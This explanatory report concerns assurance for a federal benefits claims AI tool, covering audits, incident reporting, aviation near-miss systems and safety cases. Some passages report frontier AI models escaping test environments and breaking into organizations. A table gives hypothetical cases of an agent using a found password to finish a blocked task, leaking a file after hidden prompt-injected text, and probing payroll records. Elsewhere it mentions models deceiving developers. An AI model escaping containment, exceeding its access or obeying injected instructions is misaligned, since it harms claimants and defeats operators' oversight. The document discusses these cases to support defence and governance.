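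The rate at which caseworkers overrule the tool has a similar weakness. A sudden increase is a good reason to investigate, but a decrease might mean either that the tool has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking its output, and only an independent audit can distinguish the two.

### What an agency must report

If the program discovers that the tool has been wrongly denying claims for three months, federal incident-reporting rules may not require it to tell anyone outside the agency. Memo M-25-21 requires agencies to report to OMB on waivers, high-impact findings and compliance, but not on errors.

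Civilian agencies must report security incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* apply this requirement even if a contractor runs the affected system. Federal law also requires agencies to tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates the law or security policies. Read literally, "violation of law" could cover an unlawful denial of benefits, but an agency would be unlikely to read it that way because the duty to notify CISA concerns information security.

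In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In October, NIST's center CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), with ten voluntary practices for such events, which they call control incidents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

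Actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not control incidents under the agencies' definition. The table below applies the definitions to the claims program, assuming its tool has become an agent.

| Event | Security incident, which the agency must report to CISA | Control incident, covered by the voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a form and recommends 5,000 wrongful denials | Normally no | No, because it stayed within its task |
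| Hidden text makes it send a medical file to a stranger | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| It finds a caseworker's password and uses it to finish a blocked task | Yes | Yes |
| It tries to open payroll records, but ordinary software stops it | Possibly | Probably a near-miss |

The wrongful denials could easily harm the most people, but neither set of rules covers them. Separate rules for security are reasonable, because a stolen password needs a response within hours. But another agency using the same product would also benefit from hearing about the misread form.

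The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and may also apply to organizations that use such agents, but NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organization using AI to adopt them. Several would suit the claims program even if its agent is fairly simple. The program could define in advance how severe different incidents are, practice its response, give outsiders a way to report problems, and build a means of stopping the agent quickly. After an incident, the program should check that its limits on the agent work before turning the agent back on.

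The agencies also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, Johnson reported, and they caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on such systems because their agents produce more records than people can read. The claims program is easier to monitor because a person can check every action of an agent that suspends 80 payments a day.

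The last three practices call for coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are voluntary too, so a vendor whose agent misbehaved in one agency's system could choose not to tell its other customers unless a contract or another law required disclosure. Mandatory reporting is also incomplete elsewhere. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), a rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents was still waiting for White House review in November.

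### What aviation does with near-misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally won't penalize pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days, but people who report crimes or accidents aren't protected. The system has received more than two million reports.

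A similar system could help agencies learn about AI errors before they cause much harm. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at a NIST workshop in May, Turri (2026) proposed a reporting channel that removes names, together with a mandatory federal collection of incident reports that officials could investigate. A caseworker might admit that she had signed 30 denials without opening the files if she knew that her manager would never see her name. Turri also suggested linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems. Federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, so a report about one claims tool could alert every agency that lists the same product.

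However, pilots usually notice when they have nearly hit a mountain, and their own safety gives them a strong reason to prevent it from happening again. A caseworker who signs a wrongful denial may never learn that it was wrong. Voluntary reports also can't be used to estimate how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. They would supplement the random audit but couldn't replace it.

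Companies may need a legal duty to report malfunctions as well as protection from blame. Harvard's Belfer Center published a workshop report on applying aviation's methods to cybersecurity. Two of its main findings, listed on the Shostack + Friends Blog, are that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully with a voluntary system and that investigators should separate fact-finding from assigning fault. For federal AI, this could mean requiring vendors to report serious malfunctions while letting their engineers and the agency's caseworkers report smaller ones anonymously.

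NIST has begun some of the groundwork. Its report on the May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), counts malfunctions as well as attacks as AI incidents. It lists future work, including sharing information about incidents and deciding what developers, agencies and users are each responsible for. Until somebody settles these questions, the claims program could put its own reporting terms in the contract and warn other agencies directly when its audit finds a fault in a product they also use.

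## How is separate evidence joined into one case for trust?

By the time the benefits program is ready to use its tool on every claim, it may have test results, a security authorization, a report from attack testers, a measured catch rate for its caseworkers and a monitoring plan. The official who signs the impact assessment has to decide whether this evidence justifies relying on the tool. Even if each document is sound, she could sign without anyone having checked that together they support the decision.

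An assurance case is an argument that starts with a claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Its writers also state their assumptions and the doubts that would defeat the argument if justified. When the top claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical software have since adopted them. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the top claim above and the evidence below, but they can also use a table.

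### A case for the claims tool

Suppose the top claim is the program's promise to wrongly deny fewer than 1% of the people who qualify, or fewer than 7,000 of 700,000 a year. Caseworkers review every denial the tool recommends, and recommended approvals go through without review. This plan protected claimants best in the earlier comparison.

Someone who qualifies is then wrongly denied only if the tool recommends a denial and the caseworker misses the mistake. If the tool recommends denying a share d of qualifying people, and caseworkers catch a share c of those mistakes, the share of qualifying people wrongly denied is d × (1 − c).

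To estimate d, staff draw 2,000 qualifying claims at random, and the tool recommends denying 28 of them, or 1.4%. To estimate c, the program repeats the earlier catch-rate test with 300 planted wrong denials, and caseworkers catch 180, or 60%, and miss the other 40%. The best estimate of the wrongful denial rate is therefore 1.4% × 40%, or 0.56%, which is about 3,900 people a year.

Both figures come from samples, so the program also needs cautious limits. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, d is below about 2% and c is at least 54%. Multiplying 2% by the remaining 46% gives 0.92%, which is still under the promised 1%. The program can have 95% confidence in this result, because the two 2.5% chances that a limit is wrong add up to at most 5%. Confidence falls quickly as a case depends on more results. With ten results at 95% confidence each, the same calculation would guarantee only 50% confidence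 in all ten.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends denying fewer than 2% of people who qualify | 28 wrong denials in 2,000 random claims | New claims resemble the sample | A new illness or rule makes claims harder |
| Caseworkers catch at least 54% of these mistakes | They caught 180 of 300 planted ones | Planted mistakes are as hard to notice as real ones | Caseworkers have less time per file than in the test |
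| No group does much worse than the rest | Separate samples from rare groups | The program chose the right groups | Errors fall on a group nobody thought of |
| Outsiders can't cause denials | Testers hid instructions to deny in employers' and clinics' records, and none worked | The testers were as capable as real attackers | A newer AI model finds a method that works |
| The program will notice if any of this changes | A daily audit of live claims and a written stopping rule | Managers follow the rule | The audit is too small to detect the change |

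The claim about caseworkers is probably the weakest. If the planted mistakes were wrong dates and the real ones are misjudged medical reports, caseworkers might catch only 30% of the real ones. The cautious limit would then be 2% × 70%, or 1.4%, and the top claim would fail. Instead of planting mistakes, the program could show each of the 28 mistakes from its own test to about 11 caseworkers. This would also give about 300 results, but they would be less informative than results from 300 separate mistakes because some mistakes are hard for everyone to catch.

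The formula also helps the program decide what to improve. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would halve the number of wrongful denials, just as halving the tool's errors would. Before launch, there are no final decisions to audit, so the program has to combine separate results. Once the tool is in use, the program can check the top claim directly by auditing a sample of final decisions.

### Strong evidence for the wrong claim

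Suppose skilled testers attack the tool for a month and never get it to approve an unqualified claim. This would be valuable evidence in a case that the tool resists fraud, but not in a case that it avoids wrongful denials, because every attack was aimed at an approval. A former employer who wants a worker's claim to fail could hide an instruction in a wage record telling the tool to deny it, and nobody has tested that.

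The vendor's 99% score on a public benchmark doesn't belong in the table either, because the program can't work out d or c from it. A FedRAMP certification could support a claim that nobody has tampered with the tool, but it doesn't help the program work out d or c.

A case can also count the same evidence twice. If the vendor and an outside consultant both report that the tool is accurate, but both tested it on the same 500 claims, their reports amount to a single result.

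### If the tool decides alone

Without caseworkers, c is zero and the rate of wrongful denials is d. The 2,000-claim test that supported the top claim now contradicts it, because 1.4% is more than the promised 1%. To have 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the program would need a tool that wrongly recommended denying no more than 12 of the 2,000 claims.

Even then, the argument would be more fragile. Suppose a new illness raises the tool's rate of wrong denials from 0.6% to 1.8%. If caseworkers caught 60% of those errors, wrongful denials would stay at about 0.7%, within the promised limit. If the tool decided alone, it would wrongly deny people at a rate of 12,600 a year until somebody noticed. The program would therefore need a larger audit and a faster way to stop the tool. It would also have to explain how an unreviewed denial satisfies OMB's requirement for suitable human oversight,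 since the first person to look at a claim might be the one who hears the appeal.

### How other fields match evidence to harm

An agency would waste money if it demanded this much evidence for a tool that sorts mail. Other fields have formal scales for how much evidence is enough. Developers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard, and many makers of medical software follow IEC 62304. British defense officials work with limits on the risk of death.

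| Field | Grades | How the demands rise |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | From level E (no effect on safety) to level A (a failure could destroy the aircraft) | Developers meet no objectives at E, 26 at D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A |
| Medical software | Class A (no injury possible), B (injury, but not serious) and C (death or serious injury) | Only class C requires a documented detailed design for every unit of the software |
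| British defense | A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | Between these limits, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable |

Aviation regulators also set maximum failure rates for aircraft systems, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For the software itself, DO-178C requires more careful work on more critical software, but not proof that it meets such a rate. Butler and Finelli found that testing can't feasibly provide that proof. At level A, the most critical, someone independent of the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with two at level D.

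Medical developers avoid the same problem by assuming that the software will fail and asking how badly a patient could be hurt. They can lower the software's class by adding protection outside it, much as the claims program can with a payment limit. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that safety cases are increasingly required for certifying medical devices too. The FDA, for example, has advised makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, to submit one.

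Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) also uses the safety case to manage projects. Its procedures require a team to start the case at the concept stage and develop it through design, manufacture and service. The team must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The aviation and medical scales mostly grade the worst result of a single failure, so they would understate the harm from a claims tool, where one wrongful denial rarely kills anyone but 7,000 can do a lot of damage. The British approach, ALARP, is easier to adapt. Suppose the program could prevent 400 wrongful denials by spending $500,000 a year on better handwriting recognition. Although the program already meets its 1% limit, ALARP would still require the improvement, because it costs $1,250 per denial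 prevented, which is small compared with an average award of $12,000 a year.

### What carries over to a language model

The aviation method depends on a specification. Developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. From level C upward, they must also show that their tests ran every statement in the code. If no test ran a line, they must find out why it is there.

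A language model runs on a fairly short program that does arithmetic with billions of numbers, which the developer set through training. The program has no line for a rule such as "deny the claim if income is above the limit". One test claim can run nearly every line, so even testing that runs them all would prove almost nothing about how the model will handle the next claim. Mathematical proof is unlikely to provide the missing evidence. Feakins and colleagues expect proof methods to struggle with large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that they are practical even for simpler software.

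Aviation engineers use traceability to justify confidence beyond what they can test. A program that depends on a language model has to rely on testing alone, which can show an error rate of 1% or 0.1% but not one in a billion.

Other parts of the method carry over well. The program can list possible harms before testing, require more evidence for worse harms, have someone independent check the work, and update the case whenever the tool changes. It can also apply the aviation method to the ordinary software around the model. For example, if the program claims that the tool never stops an existing payment without a caseworker's approval, engineers can trace that rule to a few lines of code and test every path through them.

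The agency will still lack some evidence that aircraft engineers normally have. As Feakins and colleagues point out, an aircraft is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in test flights. An agency that rents a model usually learns little about how its developer made such decisions.

### NIST's risk management frameworks

Many American organizations would start with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for any organization and any use of AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions into 72 outcomes.

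Several outcomes match parts of the claims case. Under Map 1.5, an organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, which gives the program its 1% limit. Under Measure 2.5, it shows that the system is valid and reliable and documents how far the results generalize. Measure 2.6 adds that the remaining risk must not exceed the organization's tolerance. Measure 1.1 includes writing down the risks the organization won't or can't measure, and under Manage 1.1, the organization decides whether to go ahead.

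An organization could do all this without writing an argument. The program could record its 1% limit in one document, the tool's score in another and the catch rate in a third, and then write "proceed". None of the 72 outcomes specifically requires it to explain why a 1.4% error rate and a 60% catch rate keep wrongful denials below the limit. Organizations may also choose only some of the outcomes, which NIST says "do not constitute a checklist".

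The design of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is reasonable for a guide that has to suit hospitals, banks and software companies. A federal program could use the framework to find risks it had missed, such as the failure of a vendor's supplier. But a statement that an agency "follows the AI RMF" is very weak evidence that a particular tool works.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on December 9. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0. In July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity and an outcome on fairness and bias. The claims program would still need to measure errors by group, whatever NIST's final wording.

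### The aircraft that had a safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

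Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly reduced. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

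Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The writers looked for support for that conclusion, and the safety case became what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A benefits program could easily repeat this mistake. If its managers have already announced the tool and cut staff, they will want a document that explains why the tool is fine, and the vendor will be happy to write it.

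Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she warned that there is little evidence that safety cases work, and that people can always find an argument that something is safe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, makes this worse. Hobbs reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

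Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection to using these cases. They reject other objections, such as the belief that engineers always write the case after finishing the system. But they acknowledge that all safety activities face similar questions about whether they are worth the cost. Without better evidence, an agency should use an assurance case to organize its reasoning, not to justify less testing.

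### Looking for reasons to say no

One remedy is to have someone independent attack the argument. Appointing such a person isn't enough, because the Nimrod's safety case already had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave also criticized auditors who examined the process but not the substance. A useful challenger for the claims tool would open some of the 300 planted files and judge whether the mistakes in them were realistic. Paying the challenger the same fee whether or not the tool passes would help.

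Another remedy is to write down the doubts. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good case must also address why a system may be unsafe. In the claims program, each doubt in the table could have a named owner and a deadline for resolving it. The official could then see which doubts remained open before she signed. On the Nimrod, 40% of the risks were still open at sign-off.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Some AI researchers have suggested going further and reviewing a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are skeptical, saying that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea was meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Still, a short opposing argument seems worthwhile for the claims tool, since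 a caseworker and a statistician could probably write one in a week.

Writers can also state how confident they are in each part. The program is 95% confident that sampling error hasn't misled it about d and c, but it can't give a similar figure for whether the planted mistakes were realistic. Engineers have proposed formulas that combine these judgments into one confidence figure for the whole case. Some give implausible results, so the official would learn more from a short list that puts the weakest part first.

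Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wants them to be short, easy to understand and written with help from the people who operate the system. For the claims tool, that means the caseworkers, who know which forms people find confusing. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) now warns of the pitfalls of the Nimrod safety case in its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, which also treats confidence in the case as one of five key facets.

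### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI developers have begun to use the same idea for much larger risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AISI made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have published templates, including one for an "inability argument", which developers can use to argue that a model can't cause a certain harm. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it fails at the necessary tasks.

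The argument that a developer's AI is incapable of a cyberattack can stop being true when its next model is released. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was incapable of such attacks. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse.

Feakins and colleagues think that most of this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. They object that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, while safety engineers begin during design. They also found a published argument that went directly from test evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was sufficient. The claims program would make the same mistake if it used its test score as direct support for the promise about wrongful denials and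 left out the caseworkers.

In their example, the top claim is that a frontier system won't lead to a catastrophe. They consider two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. They present the example as an illustration, not as proof that any real model is safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks that arguing for a conclusion makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The claims example partly supports both sides. Staff needed the formula to see that the program's catch rate mattered as much as the tool's accuracy, but a manager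 who wanted to launch could have planted 300 easy mistakes and put the results into the same formula.

Governments have mostly required these arguments for particular fields and not for AI in general. In England, the company that supplies health software and the health service organization that uses it must each write a clinical safety case, including when the software uses AI. Requiring both makes sense because the supplier knows the product and the hospital knows its patients and staff. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a framework for examining their use of AI (OCC, 2026). The framework sorts systems into risk tiers and covers testing, monitoring and independent challenge.

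M-25-21 doesn't require an assurance case, but an agency could attach one to the impact assessment it already has to write. The claims program's table and formula would fit on two pages. The independent reviewer would then have five claims and five doubts to investigate, and could start by checking how hard the planted mistakes were.
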